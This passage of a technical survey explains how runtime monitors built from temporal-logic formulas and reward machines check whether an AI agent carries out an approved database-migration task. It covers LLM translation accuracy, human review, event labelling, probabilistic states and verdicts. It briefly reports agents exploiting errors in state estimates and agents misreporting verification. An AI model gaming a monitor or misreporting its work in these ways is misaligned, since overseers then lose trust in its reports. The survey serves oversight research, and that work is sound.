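A program can find a separating trace by joining one formula to the negation of the other, compiling the result and searching for the shortest path to an accepting state. It then repeats these steps with the formulas swapped. If neither search finds a path, the two formulas are equivalent, meaning that exactly the same traces satisfy both. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) uses this kind of equivalence test to score translations. LLMon, an interactive system that Andresel and colleagues discuss, uses separating traces to help users choose between several readings of a requirement.

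The search needs at least two candidate formulas, which the writer can get by asking the model more than once. Newcomb and Ochoa ran each of six models five times on every requirement. On average, only 37% of the pairs of formulas from GPT 5.2 had the same structure, although some of the other pairs were logically equivalent. The writer can also alter a draft to imitate mistakes that models and people often make, such as reversing a conditional, dropping an "always" or exchanging the strong and weak "until". For each altered version, the overseer then judges a trace that satisfies either the draft or the altered version, but not both.

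A small automaton allows a more thorough test that covers every transition from states in which the task is unfinished but still possible. The records automaton has four such states and four events, so there are 16 transitions to check. For each one, a program can generate the shortest trace that takes the transition and then completes the task, except for the six transitions that lead into the trap, where the trace ends without completion. The trace for a second copy in the "verified" state is b, c, v, c, s, so this test would have exposed the ambiguity even if nobody had suspected it.

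Sixteen traces cannot cover everything the overseer may care about. A difference that matters to them may appear only after several repetitions, or may involve something that no event records, so even a correctly translated formula can miss what they wanted.

### How well language models translate

Four of the works already mentioned measured how often models translate English into LTL correctly. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) also measured this, using a test designed to show how accuracy depends on the formula's complexity. The table gives all of these results except those of Ma and colleagues, which appear above.

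| Study | Test set | What counts as correct | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andresel and colleagues | 70 requirements, including many rewordings | equivalent to a reference formula | 78.6% |
| Quansah and Bonnah | about 22,000 requirements from 13 fields | equivalent to a reference formula | 27.8% |
| Bayat and colleagues | 5,900 sentences made from random formulas | equivalent to a reference formula | 69.0% |
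| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 requirements from real documents | a human judge finds the meaning right | 83% on the first attempt |

Equivalence is a much stricter standard than valid syntax. Quansah and Bonnah's system, NeuroNL2LTL, produced valid syntax 93.7% of the time but an equivalent formula only 27.8% of the time. The system also rejects formulas that are contradictory or true of every run, yet 71.6% of its wrong translations passed these checks. In a sample of 100 wrong translations that passed, 41 grouped the parts incorrectly, for example by writing (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). Another 28 confused "until" with the weak until or a related operator.

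LTLGuard, a system from Andresel and colleagues, uses models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, small enough for a company to run on its own computers. It shows the model examples similar to the input with their formulas, restricts the output to valid syntax, and returns any parsing errors to the model for correction. These steps raised the score of the best of four models from 68.5% to 78.6%, and that of the weakest from 7.1% to 40.0%.

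Bayat and colleagues generated random formulas with up to 80 symbols and temporal operators nested up to nine deep. Fixed rules turned each formula into English, and three language models reworded the sentences. The best translator, Claude Opus 4.7, translated 69.0% of the sentences correctly when the prompt included a few examples. All five models did worse on more complex formulas. When the other measures stayed the same, increasing the size of the formula's automaton by one standard deviation cut the odds of success by more than half. Sentence length mattered much less. A long description of a simple sequence may therefore be easier to translate than a short sentence with nested conditions. Translating each clause separately keeps the formulas small.

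These sentences used abstract symbols in place of real events. When Bayat and colleagues replaced the symbols with coloured regions for a robot to visit, Opus 4.7's score fell to 48.4%. An overseer's request also refers to real things, so the lower score may be closer to what a writer should expect.

Results on real requirements were better. In Newcomb and Ochoa's study, GPT 5.2 translated 83% of requirements correctly on the first attempt, and the other five models translated 63% to 81% correctly. With five attempts, each model produced at least one correct formula for 87% to 93% of the requirements. The extra attempts help only if someone can pick out the correct formula, and separating traces can be used for that too.

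Even some short requirements were hard to translate. One allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of first attempts to translate it were correct. Models often wrote that the override is allowed when neither condition holds but omitted that it is forbidden when either does. A similar mistake in the records task would be to translate "switch only after verification" as G (v → F s). This formula requires a switch after every verification but does not forbid switching before verification, so the trace b, c, s satisfies it.

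### Why the scores cannot be compared

These scores cannot be used to rank the systems, because the tests differ in almost everything that affects a score. For example, a human judge can accept any reasonable reading of a sentence, while an equivalence test accepts only the reading that the reference formula expresses. On 36 difficult sentences, Andresel and colleagues found that LTLGuard scored 50.0% when it had to match an expert's reading and 63.9% when other plausible readings also counted. One of the sentences begins "Whenever a and b do not hold", which can mean that neither holds or that at least one of them does not.

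Overlap between the examples and the test matters even more. Fifteen of the 36 test sentences had the same structure as examples in LTLGuard's collection. The strict score rose from 50.0% to 75.0% when those examples were included.

The quality of the test sentences also affects the scores. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the sentences that every model had failed on and rewrote those that needed it, 29.3% of all the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points. The tested models also differ in age. Quansah and Bonnah compared their system with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are much older than Claude Opus 4.7 and scored about 15% when given examples. Stronger models have come out since all these tests, so current error rates may be lower.

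All four studies in the table use LTL for runs that never end, so they provide little evidence of how well models handle the end of a task. One of LTLGuard's test sentences was "The system shall eventually reach a safe state." The model answered F safe, but the reference formula was G F safe. For a task that ends, the first formula accepts a run that reaches a safe state and then leaves it, while the second requires the last step to be safe. An overseer would probably want the second, but the sentence could mean either.

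Translation into other formal languages is also unreliable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the bottleneck in checking agents' plans. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, had the right meaning.

Letting a person correct the draft can make the translation much more accurate. Andresel and colleagues report earlier results on the same 36 sentences for nl2spec, an interactive system that pairs each fragment of a sentence with a fragment of the formula. The user can correct one pair without rewriting the whole formula. Corrections raised accuracy from 44.4% to 86.1% with OpenAI's Codex as the model, and from 33.3% to 58.3% with GPT-3.5. The test is small, and users need to be able to read pieces of a formula to make these corrections.

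### Reward machines written by a model

A language model can also write a reward machine directly. In *ARM-FM* (Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), the model starts from a task description and a picture of the environment. It produces the states and transitions, Python code that detects the events, and a plain-language instruction for each state. A second model criticizes the draft, and the two repeat this for several rounds. A person can optionally approve or correct the result.

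Castanyer and colleagues used the generated machines to train agents in grid puzzles, simulated robot tasks and a world resembling Minecraft, where the agent had to collect wood, stone and iron before it could mine a diamond. The agent learned to complete this sequence consistently with the machine's rewards, but made little progress when trained by the same method without them.

This is good evidence that the generated stages lead toward the goal, but weaker evidence that the machines would reject work an overseer would reject. A machine can guide training very well and still lack a transition for a forbidden shortcut, especially if the environment contains no such shortcut.

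In a separate test, open models wrote machines, code and instructions for 1,000 grid tasks, and another language model judged whether they were correct. Larger models scored higher. Mistral-Small scored higher on the machine's structure than on the code that detects events. These scores are less reliable than an equivalence test because they come from a language model.

If one model writes both the machine and the code, the same misunderstanding can affect both. Suppose the model takes "copy finished" to mean that the copying tool has exited. The state names will look right to the overseer, but the code will report c even when the copy is empty. Traces such as b, c, v, s test only the transitions, so the writer should also run the code on recorded agent runs with known results.

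### Whether people can check a formula by reading it

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can tell what a specification allows. Its specifications used signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and numerical thresholds to the operators of LTL. The 62 participants were volunteers from the general public and from formal methods research groups. Each judged 30 cases from a set of 60. Each case showed the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a specification for the blue team's plans. Participants decided whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

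An overseer faces much the same question when deciding whether a formula guarantees the result they want. Participants averaged 45% correct, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants' answers were mostly right for valid specifications but mostly wrong for specifications that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. An overseer with the same bias would tend to approve a formula that leaves out a requirement such as F s. Experience helped somewhat, but the 13 participants familiar with formal methods were about as confident when wrong as when right.

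The game was new to everyone, so an overseer who knows the task well may do better. But training has not yet solved the problem. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried active learning, in which people work through the material themselves. Participants averaged 65% accuracy, with no significant difference between those who had no active learning, active learning alone, or active learning with feedback.

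Writing formulas is also difficult, even for people with training. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) ran four rounds of surveys on LTL. The first round used 90 students to find revealing questions. The later rounds tested 57 students, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The share of wrong answers depended on the direction of translation:

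| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

The most common writing error was leaving out an "always", which made a rule apply at only one moment. When reading, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 treated "until" as the weak until. Under that reading, ¬c U b would let the agent finish without ever making a backup. Others believed that in "x until y", x must become false when y becomes true. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these two readings as timelines in slides about a tutor for LTL. Misconceptions also affect the finite version of the logic, and *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues) reports mistakes even among experts.

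The evidence that rewriting a formula in English helps overseers check it is weak. Siu and colleagues showed participants specifications as formulas, indented English or decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Bayat and colleagues' system uses fixed rules to turn each generated formula back into English and asks the user to confirm it, but they leave studying the effect of this step to future work. A faithful rewording can also preserve the original ambiguity. For example, ¬s W v becomes "traffic does not switch until the copy is verified", which sounds right to an overseer who wants every copy verified, even though the formula allows any number of switches after one verification.

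Generated explanations may help more, because they can make the model's assumptions explicit. Newcomb and Ochoa found them useful when judging difficult translations, but both are researchers who know the logic. In Quansah and Bonnah's evaluation of their system, people rated its explanations as fluent and accurate. These ratings do not show whether a reader would notice an incorrect formula.

The evidence for example traces is indirect but more encouraging. In the last three rounds of the surveys by Greenman and colleagues, participants judged whether a trace satisfied a formula. About 11% of these answers showed a misconception, much lower than the error rate for writing formulas. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs alongside a specification, though they did not test this.

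An overseer judging runs in plain words has an easier job than these participants, who still had to read the formula, but the affirmation bias may remain. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the earlier survey data and found signs that people were worse at recognizing traces that broke a formula than traces that satisfied it. They also suggest having people choose which of several specifications is valid rather than approve a single one. The same approach could work with runs. The writer can show the overseer b, c, v, c, s beside b, c, v, c, v, s and ask whether they would accept both, one or neither.

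## Turning the agent's activity into events the automaton can read

Even a correct automaton misleads the overseer if it receives false events. The agent produces commands, outputs and messages, and the labeller must infer from these whether b, c, v or s has happened. Its accuracy depends mostly on the evidence it uses. Where good evidence takes too much time or too many resources to collect, the monitor can keep a probability for each state of the automaton instead of a single current state.

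### The labelling function

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a labelling function as L: S × A × S → 2^P, where S is the set of situations the agent can be in, A is the set of its actions and P is the set of events. The function takes the situation before an action, the action and the situation afterwards, and returns the events that hold at that step. In the records task, it returns b, c, v, s or nothing.

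This definition suits a robot in a simulated office, where a program can look up the exact situation. Nobody has such a complete description of a company's databases, so Alamdari and colleagues define the function over the record of the agent's work, as L: (I × O)⁺ → 2^P. Here I is the set of possible inputs to the agent, O is the set of its possible outputs, and the plus sign means a sequence of one or more input-output pairs. The labeller can therefore use the whole history, which it needs for "copy verified" because a last line reading "0 mismatches" does not identify the copy that the script compared.

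Each event's details can record which copy it was. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, treats every tool call as a typed event tied to named entities and to the context in which it ran. For the records task, those details would include the database, the region and the time.

A labeller can use only what the log contains. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* concluded from recorded runs that a monitor's usefulness depends at least as much on the contents of the log as on how expressive the rule language is. If a log records each command but not its result, no labeller can distinguish a copy that finished from one that crashed.

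### Ranking the evidence

Evidence for an event can come from the agent's tool calls, the results of those calls, independent checks of the outside world, or a language model's reading of text. For "copy verified", the possibilities run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|
| The agent writes "the copy is verified" | The agent skipped the comparison or misread its result |
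| The agent ran the comparison script | The script crashed or is still running |
| The script ended without an error | It compared only a sample, or ended normally after finding differences |
| The script's output lists no mismatches | The agent wrote the script, and it compares the wrong tables |
| A separate job compared row counts and checksums | Customers changed records during the comparison |

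A checksum is a short number computed from the data that almost always changes if any value changes. Comparing row counts confirms only that the new database has the right number of records, so a copy with every telephone number missing would pass. The separate job is stronger evidence because the company's engineers can write it before the task starts and run it with a login that the agent can't use.

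Language models are useful where evidence comes as free text, such as an email from the hosting company confirming a backup. But if a model reads only the agent's summary, its judgment can be no more reliable than that summary. *Lean4Agent* (2026), a system for verifying agents' workflows, evaluates a condition as a formal proposition if possible, and calls external Python programs for facts such as whether a web address responds. It uses a language model only to judge conditions defined solely in natural language, with help from feedback such as error messages from software tests.

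The strongest check may take hours on a large database, so the labeller should not run it at every step. It can wait until the comparison script's output lists no mismatches, then start the separate job and emit v only if that job also finds none.

### Attempts, results and unknown outcomes

When the copying tool crashes, the log still contains a call to it. If the labeller emitted c for that call, the automaton would move to "copied" after the first crash, and the monitor would show the agent one milestone ahead of its actual progress. Anand and colleagues avoid this by using separate events for attempts and confirmed successes.

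Many tools start a long job in the background and immediately return a message such as "copy started", so a normal reply to a call does not always mean success. In such cases, the labeller should wait for the job's completion record.

Conversely, if the command that switches traffic times out, the switch may still have gone through. The automaton has no input for "unknown", so the labeller should emit nothing and check where customers' requests are now going. If it treats the timeout as a failure, the monitor could still report "verified" when the company is already running on the new database.

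### How a wrong event spreads

The simplest monitor feeds the labeller's best guess at each step straight into the automaton. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* that an error in one state then carries over into all later ones. Suppose the labeller emits b because the backup command ran, though the disk was full and no backup exists. The automaton moves to "backed up". If the agent then copies, verifies and switches correctly, the automaton reaches "done", and no later event moves it back to the start.

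Some false events do less harm. After a false c, the automaton stays in "copied" while the agent keeps working on the copy. Until the real copy finishes, the monitor reports progress that has not happened. The second c then leaves the state unchanged, but it is now correct.

False events that arrive out of turn are more disruptive. A false s in the "backed up" state sends a good run into the trap. If the labeller misses the real backup, the run also ends up in the trap, because the next c arrives in the start state and breaks the ordering rule. The guarantee that Alamdari and colleagues prove for their monitor assumes correct labels, so it doesn't cover these errors.

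The monitor can recover from a wrong label if it stores the evidence behind each one. Once someone finds the mistake, the monitor can correct the label and replay the trace through the automaton from that step, which takes almost no time.

### False events over a long run

Suppose the labeller has a 2% chance of emitting the next milestone's event at each step where that milestone has not happened. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false advance over 50 such steps is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

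Requiring two independent confirmations cuts the false-positive rate per step to 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, so the chance of a false advance in 50 steps is 1 − 0.9996^50, or about 2%. But if each check misses 5% of true events, requiring both to confirm an event misses almost 10%, and a missed milestone can send the automaton into the trap. Repeating a failed check before the agent goes on to the next milestone reduces this risk.

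A single check would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% per step to keep the risk of a false event over 50 steps below 5%. Such a low rate is hard to demonstrate, because a company would have to check about 3,000 steps by hand and find no false events to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%.

### Checks that fail together

Two checks are independent only if an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. Suppose one job compares row counts between the old and new databases and another compares checksums, but both read the database addresses from the same settings file. If the file lists the old database twice, both jobs compare it with itself and find a match.

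The benefit of a second check depends on how often it repeats the first one's mistakes. With a 2% false-positive rate for the first check, the figures are:

| Share of the first check's false positives that the second repeats | False advances per step | Chance of at least one in 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 0.04% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 50% | 1% | 39% |
| 100% | 2% | 64% |

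Having a second language model read the same log is weak confirmation, because a misleading log can make both models wrong. Two checks are more reliable when they use different data, code and logins.

Errors at different steps can also share a cause. If a labeller always misreads a certain warning, the mistake will recur in runs where that warning appears and may never occur in others. The chance of at least one false advance may then be lower than 64%, but having the labeller reread the warning will not expose the error.

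### A probability for each state

Toro Icarte and colleagues assumed that their event detectors worked perfectly, and admitted that this is "unrealistic in many real world problems". They added that if a detector fails with a known probability, it is unclear what the machine's next state should be. Later researchers have answered this by giving every state a probability. At each step, the monitor:

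1. gets from the labeller the probability that each event has just happened;
2. takes each state's current probability, multiplies it by the probability of each possible label, and moves the result to the state that the automaton's transition table gives for that label;
3. adds up what has arrived in each state.

The probability in the first item is usually lower than the detector's accuracy, because most steps contain no event. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot in an office of 108 squares, two of which have coffee machines. The robot's coffee detector is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. When the detector fires, the probability that the robot has found coffee is only 65%, because the other 106 squares can all produce false detections.

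The same calculation applies to the records task. If a milestone happens at one step in 50, and the detector is right 98% of the time both when a milestone happens and when it doesn't, only half of its detections are correct. If a second, independent check of equal accuracy also detects the milestone, the probability that it happened rises to 98%.

Suppose the monitor assigns 100% to "backed up", and the labeller gives c a probability of 65%. The monitor then moves 65% to "copied" and leaves 35% on "backed up". At the next step, the labeller gives v a probability of 90%. The probabilities become 58.5% for "verified", 31.5% for the trap, 6.5% for "copied" and 3.5% for "backed up".

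The 58.5% figure for the trap is probably too high. A comparison with the original is very unlikely to succeed unless the copy has finished, so a likely v is also evidence for the earlier c. The update doesn't account for this because it treats each label separately. Even so, the figure is high enough to clearly justify running the separate comparison job before the agent switches any traffic.

Treating labels separately causes a bigger problem when the labeller reads the same evidence repeatedly. In the coffee example, the robot stays on one square and the detector gives the same reading three times. The calculated probability that the robot has coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then 96%, though the repeated readings add no new evidence.

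Li and colleagues found that agents trained on such estimates can learn to rely on the errors in them. One simulated robot had to clean a kitchen but could not tell which chores needed doing until it went in. It often stayed in the entrance hall, where its estimated probability that each chore was already done started small and grew with every step until the kitchen seemed clean. Another robot, searching for gold, kept digging in one unpromising square to raise its estimate.

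To avoid this in the records task, the monitor should count repeated readings of the same log only once and update again only after a check has run on fresh data. Li and colleagues mention a similar fix for the gold task, updating the estimate only on the first dig in each square, but the fix doesn't extend easily to settings where situations rarely repeat exactly.

The paper proposes training a neural network to estimate the automaton's state directly from the whole history. In each of four simulated tasks, the network's estimates were more accurate than those from two simpler methods, feeding in the best guess and updating the probabilities step by step. Agents that used the network did about as well as agents with perfect labels, while the simpler methods worked in some tasks and failed in others. In a driving task, for example, an agent using best guesses often reversed through a red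 light that was outside its camera's view.

The network needs examples labelled with the true state. Li and colleagues used 2,000 recorded runs for each of the three larger tasks. A company that moves databases every week might collect enough, but a company doing it once could not. In the driving task, GPT-4o worked almost as well as a specially trained labeller when combined with either simpler method, so a general model can sometimes supply the event labels without training data.

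### Learning the machine from noisy labels

Researchers have also tried to learn the reward machine itself from unreliable labels. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, introduced a method called Prob-IRM and tested it in small grid worlds. Agents trained with it performed about as well as agents with handmade machines. The 2026 version replaces the original lookup tables with neural networks, so it can also handle tasks with continuous movement. It works as follows:

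1. The agent attempts the task many times, and the labeller gives a probability for each event at each step.
2. For each attempt, a program generates ten possible clean traces by including each event with its estimated probability.
3. A logic-learning program looks for a small machine that classifies these traces correctly. It pays a penalty for each trace it gets wrong, so it can ignore an unlikely trace instead of adding states to explain it.
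4. The agent trains with the new machine. If the machine's final probabilities disagree too much with the known outcomes, the program learns another.

Prob-IRM assumes that someone always knows for certain whether an attempt has ended and whether it succeeded. In the main tests, Parac and colleagues mostly varied only the detector for the first required event, whose detections were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. Prob-IRM solved two coffee and mail delivery tasks at all three levels. It also learned to visit four locations in order at 100% and 90%, but did worse at 80%. An older method that treats every label as true solved all three tasks with perfect labels but did much worse with noisy ones.

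When detections were right 80% of the time, agents did well on sequences of up to three locations, began to do worse at four and did much worse at five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of recording a successful run without a labelling error falls exponentially with the number of steps in the sequence. The records task has four milestones, so with detectors this poor it would be near the limit of what agents could handle.

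An overseer who has approved a task already has its milestones and rarely needs to learn them from data. Learning can even omit a milestone. If the robot can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine, Prob-IRM learns an automaton that requires the office but not the coffee. Similarly, if a company's copying tool always made a backup before starting, an automaton learned from past runs might not require a backup, and a repaired plan that used another tool could then skip it.

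Two of the experiments are useful even when the overseer supplies the automaton. In one, Parac and colleagues replaced the probabilities with a fixed cutoff, above which the system treated an event as certain. When detections were right 80% of the time, a cutoff of 0.7 worked well, but a cutoff of 0.9 rejected every event and the agent learned nothing. Anyone who chooses a cutoff therefore needs to know how reliable the detector is.

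In the other, all the detectors for the coffee task were noisy, and a correct handmade machine did worse than the learned one. Each step wrongly added a little probability to the accepting state, until the total was high enough to end some attempts early. The same error can build up in the records automaton. If the labeller gives s a probability of 0.5% at each step while the automaton is in "verified", the probability of "done" reaches 22% after 50 steps in which nothing happens. An independent check of where traffic is going should confirm that s occurred before the monitor reports the task as finished.

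These methods resolve the question that Toro Icarte and colleagues left open about the next state, and they allow a machine to be learned from noisy labels. But Prob-IRM still needs a fixed list of events and a labeller that someone else has built. Parac and colleagues describe one earlier method that improves its labelling while it learns the machine, but that method has to recognize when the agent returns to an earlier situation. This is easy on a grid but much harder in a company's computer systems, where logs, files and customer records keep changing.

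## Running the monitor and measuring progress

Each time the labeller emits an event, the monitor looks up the automaton's next state. It can use that state to report to the overseer whether the agent can still complete the task as approved and how many milestones remain. A program can calculate both for every state before the agent starts, so the monitor needs little computation during the run.

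### Four verdicts

A verdict depends on the trace so far and on every way it could continue. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, use four verdicts that go back to work by Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart:

- Permanently satisfied: the trace satisfies the formula, and so does every continuation.
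- Currently satisfied: the trace satisfies the formula, but some continuation does not.
- Currently violated: the trace does not satisfy the formula, but some continuation does.
- Permanently violated: the trace does not satisfy the formula, and no continuation does.

Exactly one of these verdicts applies after every trace. "Currently violated" is the normal verdict for unfinished work and doesn't imply that the agent did anything wrong. The records task starts with this verdict because, if the session ended before the agent did anything, traffic would still be going to the old database.

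Each state of the automaton has a fixed verdict. An accepting state is permanently satisfied if every state reachable from it is also accepting, and currently satisfied otherwise. A non-accepting state is permanently violated if no accepting state is reachable from it, and currently violated otherwise. A program can find these verdicts with two searches that follow transitions backwards and mark every state they reach. The first starts from the accepting states, and any state it leaves unmarked is permanently violated. The second starts from the non-accepting states, and any state it leaves unmarked is permanently satisfied.

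In the records automaton, the first search starts at q4 and marks q3, q2, q1 and q0, so only the trap is permanently violated. The second search marks every state except q4, which is therefore permanently satisfied. That leaves q0 to q3 as currently violated. Here is a run in which the copying tool fails and the agent finds another method:

| Step | What happens | Event | State | What remains of the formula | Verdict |
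|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent looks up passwords | none | q0 | all four parts | currently violated |
| 2 | The backup completes | b | q1 | (¬v W c) ∧ (¬s W v) ∧ F s | currently violated |
| 3 | The copying tool crashes | none | q1 | unchanged | currently violated |
| 4 | The tool crashes again | none | q1 | unchanged | currently violated |
| 5 | The agent exports the records to files | none | q1 | unchanged | currently violated |
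| 6 | The last file finishes loading | c | q2 | (¬s W v) ∧ F s | currently violated |
| 7 | The comparison finds no mismatches | v | q3 | F s | currently violated |
| 8 | Traffic moves to the new database | s | q4 | true | permanently satisfied |

If the agent had skipped the comparison and switched traffic at step 7, the verdict would have been permanently violated.

No state of this automaton is currently satisfied, because nothing can undo the task once it is complete. The longer formula requires a new verification after every copy. If the monitor keeps running after the switch, a finished task is only currently satisfied under this formula, because the agent could copy the records again and switch traffic to the unverified copy. The overseer therefore has a reason to end the session while the result is still good.

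Some monitors, such as Alamdari and colleagues' TRAC, use only three verdicts, which TRAC calls "satisfied", "violated" and "not violated or satisfied yet". Before verification, both ¬s W v and F s get the third verdict. But if the run stopped at that point, the first would pass and the second would fail. For a task that ends, the overseer needs to be able to distinguish a rule the agent has kept so far from work it still has to do.

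The verdict can also be "currently violated" when the task has become impossible, because the automaton may contain paths that can no longer happen. Suppose someone deletes the old database at step 4 and the backup is unreadable. Nobody can finish the task, but the verdict is still "currently violated" because the automaton has a path labelled c, v, s from q1 to q4. Winkler and colleagues give a purely logical example, in which a number must rise at every step and must equal 2 at some point, and its first two values are 0 and 3. The number has already passed 2, so the requirement can't be met, but an automaton that treats "the number rose" and "the number equals 2" as unrelated events still has a path to acceptance. A verdict of "permanently violated" is therefore strong evidence that the agent cannot complete the task as approved, provided the labels are right, while "currently violated"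 is weak evidence that it can.

### Rewriting the formula

The monitor does not need a compiled automaton. It can keep the formula and, after each step, rewrite it into what the agent still owes. This is called progression, and Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza developed it in 2000 to guide planning programs. The procedure that produced the six states of the records task was an informal version of it. The main rules are:

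- An event becomes "true" if it happened at this step and "false" if it did not.
- For "and", "or" and "not", the monitor rewrites each part separately.
- X φ becomes φ.
- F φ becomes (φ rewritten) ∨ F φ. Either φ holds now or the agent still owes it.
- G φ becomes (φ rewritten) ∧ G φ.
- φ U ψ becomes (ψ rewritten) ∨ ((φ rewritten) ∧ (φ U ψ)), and W follows the same pattern.

These rules assume that another step will follow. At the last step of a trace there is none, so F φ is true only if φ holds there, and X φ is false.

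Winkler and colleagues rewrite the formula twice at each step, once as if the trace ended there and once as if it continued. The first result shows whether the trace satisfies the formula now. The second is the remaining formula, which they pass to a solver. If the trace satisfies the formula now, the solver checks whether any continuation could violate the remaining formula; otherwise, it checks whether any continuation could satisfy it.

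At step 7 of the run above, the monitor starts with (¬s W v) ∧ F s and reads v. This satisfies ¬s W v, so only F s remains for the rest of the trace. F s would be false if the trace ended at this step, but a later s would satisfy it, so the verdict is "currently violated".

The solver matters when the remaining parts conflict. Suppose the overseer has also approved a rule that the agent may not switch traffic once the company announces a traffic freeze. If the freeze comes before the switch, the remaining formula contains both G ¬s and F s. Rewriting alone does not turn either part into "false", so the contradiction could go unnoticed until the session ends. TRAC has no such solver and would report "not violated or satisfied yet". Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that progression can miss verdicts in this way, and cite an argument that such cases rarely occur in real specifications. They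 may be more common when overseers add rules to a task already under way.

A monitor that runs a separate automaton for each part of the formula has the same gap. After the freeze, the automaton for G ¬s is currently satisfied and the one for F s is currently violated, but neither is in a trap. To tell whether the task is still possible, the monitor needs an automaton for the whole formula or a solver.

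Progression makes it easier to change the specification during a run. Alamdari and colleagues point out that the monitor can add or remove a rule without compiling anything again. When a rule is added, the monitor should replay the stored trace through it from the beginning. Suppose the overseer adds ¬v W c after the copy has finished. If the monitor applies the rule only from that point on, it does not process the earlier c, and the next verification will break the rule.

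### What it costs to compile an automaton

In the worst case, a formula of length n needs an automaton with on the order of 2^(2^n) states, which is 65,536 for n = 4 and more than four billion for n = 5. Progression avoids building the whole automaton in advance, but each rewriting can double the length of the formula. With suitable simplification, the number of different remaining formulas is finite and each one corresponds to a state of the automaton, so progression in effect builds only the part of the automaton that the run visits.

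Winkler and colleagues compared the two methods on 8,108 pairs of a formula and a trace. More than half used formulas from a 2025 competition for programs that generate controllers from logical specifications. The rest used rules that a program had extracted from the event logs of real business processes, joined into one large formula per log. A method solved a pair if it produced the verdict for every step of the trace within 180 seconds. Progression solved 18% more pairs than compiled automata did, and a combination of the two solved about 30% more. The results for the business processes were:

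| Method | Pairs solved, out of 3,637 | Median time when solved |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled automaton (faster of two tools) | 2,621 (72%) | 0.01 s |
| Progression | 3,535 (97%) | 0.19 s |
| Both in parallel | 3,577 (98%) | 0.11 s |

The combined method starts with progression while a second thread compiles the automaton, then switches to the automaton if it is ready in time. On the competition formulas that both methods could handle, progression took about twice as long on average as the automaton method. Compiling took up more than 90% of the automaton method's time, so a company that checks many runs against the same formula would do most of the computation only once.

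In every case that progression failed to solve but the automaton solved, the final verdict was permanent. Winkler and colleagues suggest that this is because a permanent verdict requires the solver to prove that no suitable continuation exists, which is harder than finding one. An overseer relies most on permanent verdicts, so this is a reason to compile the automaton where possible.

Progression had a clearer advantage for formulas with arithmetic, such as the one requiring the rising number to equal 2. It solved 32 of 36 pairs, while the automaton method solved 19, and it was faster on every pair that both solved. No method can solve every problem of this kind, because the general problem is undecidable.

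Approved tasks are usually much smaller than these test formulas. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a system that warns of failures while an agent is running, includes handwritten LTLf safety rules for customer-service and command-line agents, and the automaton for each rule has only two to four states. The records automaton has six and compiles almost instantly. Progression becomes more attractive if the company wants to check the task together with hundreds of standing rules in a single formula.

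### Monitors compared with language-model judges

A company could use a language model instead of an automaton to read the agent's log and judge whether the agent followed the specification. Alamdari and colleagues compared this approach with TRAC in three simulated settings: a truck that delivers packages, a cooking game and a set of science experiments. They told several language-model agents the rules for each setting, recorded what the agents did, and tested how well different auditors found the violations. The truck setting had 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1 and loading package 5 at most once.

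The researchers tested four auditing methods, running each 40 times and calculating its average F1 score. In the first three, a language model checked the log against rules in plain English. The first method gave the model only the log and the rules, the second added examples of violations and compliance, and the third added both the examples and a correct list of the events at each step. In the fourth, the language model only labelled events, and TRAC tracked them by progression, restarting after each violation to find later ones.

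TRAC had the highest F1 scores in all three settings, and it did better with small labelling models than the largest models did as judges. Judges in the third group were given the correct events but did not reliably improve, which suggests that their main difficulty was reasoning about order and timing.

The comparison favours TRAC in one respect, because the researchers produced the answer key by running TRAC on perfect labels. TRAC could therefore lose points only through labelling errors. If a formula differed slightly from the English rule, a judge that followed the English would lose points for correct answers. The tested models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also well behind current ones, so the gap may now be smaller.

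The models also made labelling errors. In the science setting, they labelled 98% to 99% of events correctly, and in the cooking game all but the smallest reached 98% or 99%. In the truck setting, every model scored between 77% and 79%. Using a larger model did not help there, which suggests that the problem lay in the event definitions or in the information available to the labeller.

A second set of experiments removed labelling from the problem. The researchers generated long lists of random observations, such as a red oval beside a deer, and asked models whether each list satisfied a rule. The simple rule required one event to happen and then another at some later step. The complex rule required events in order along any one of 16 branching paths. The researchers then varied three things:

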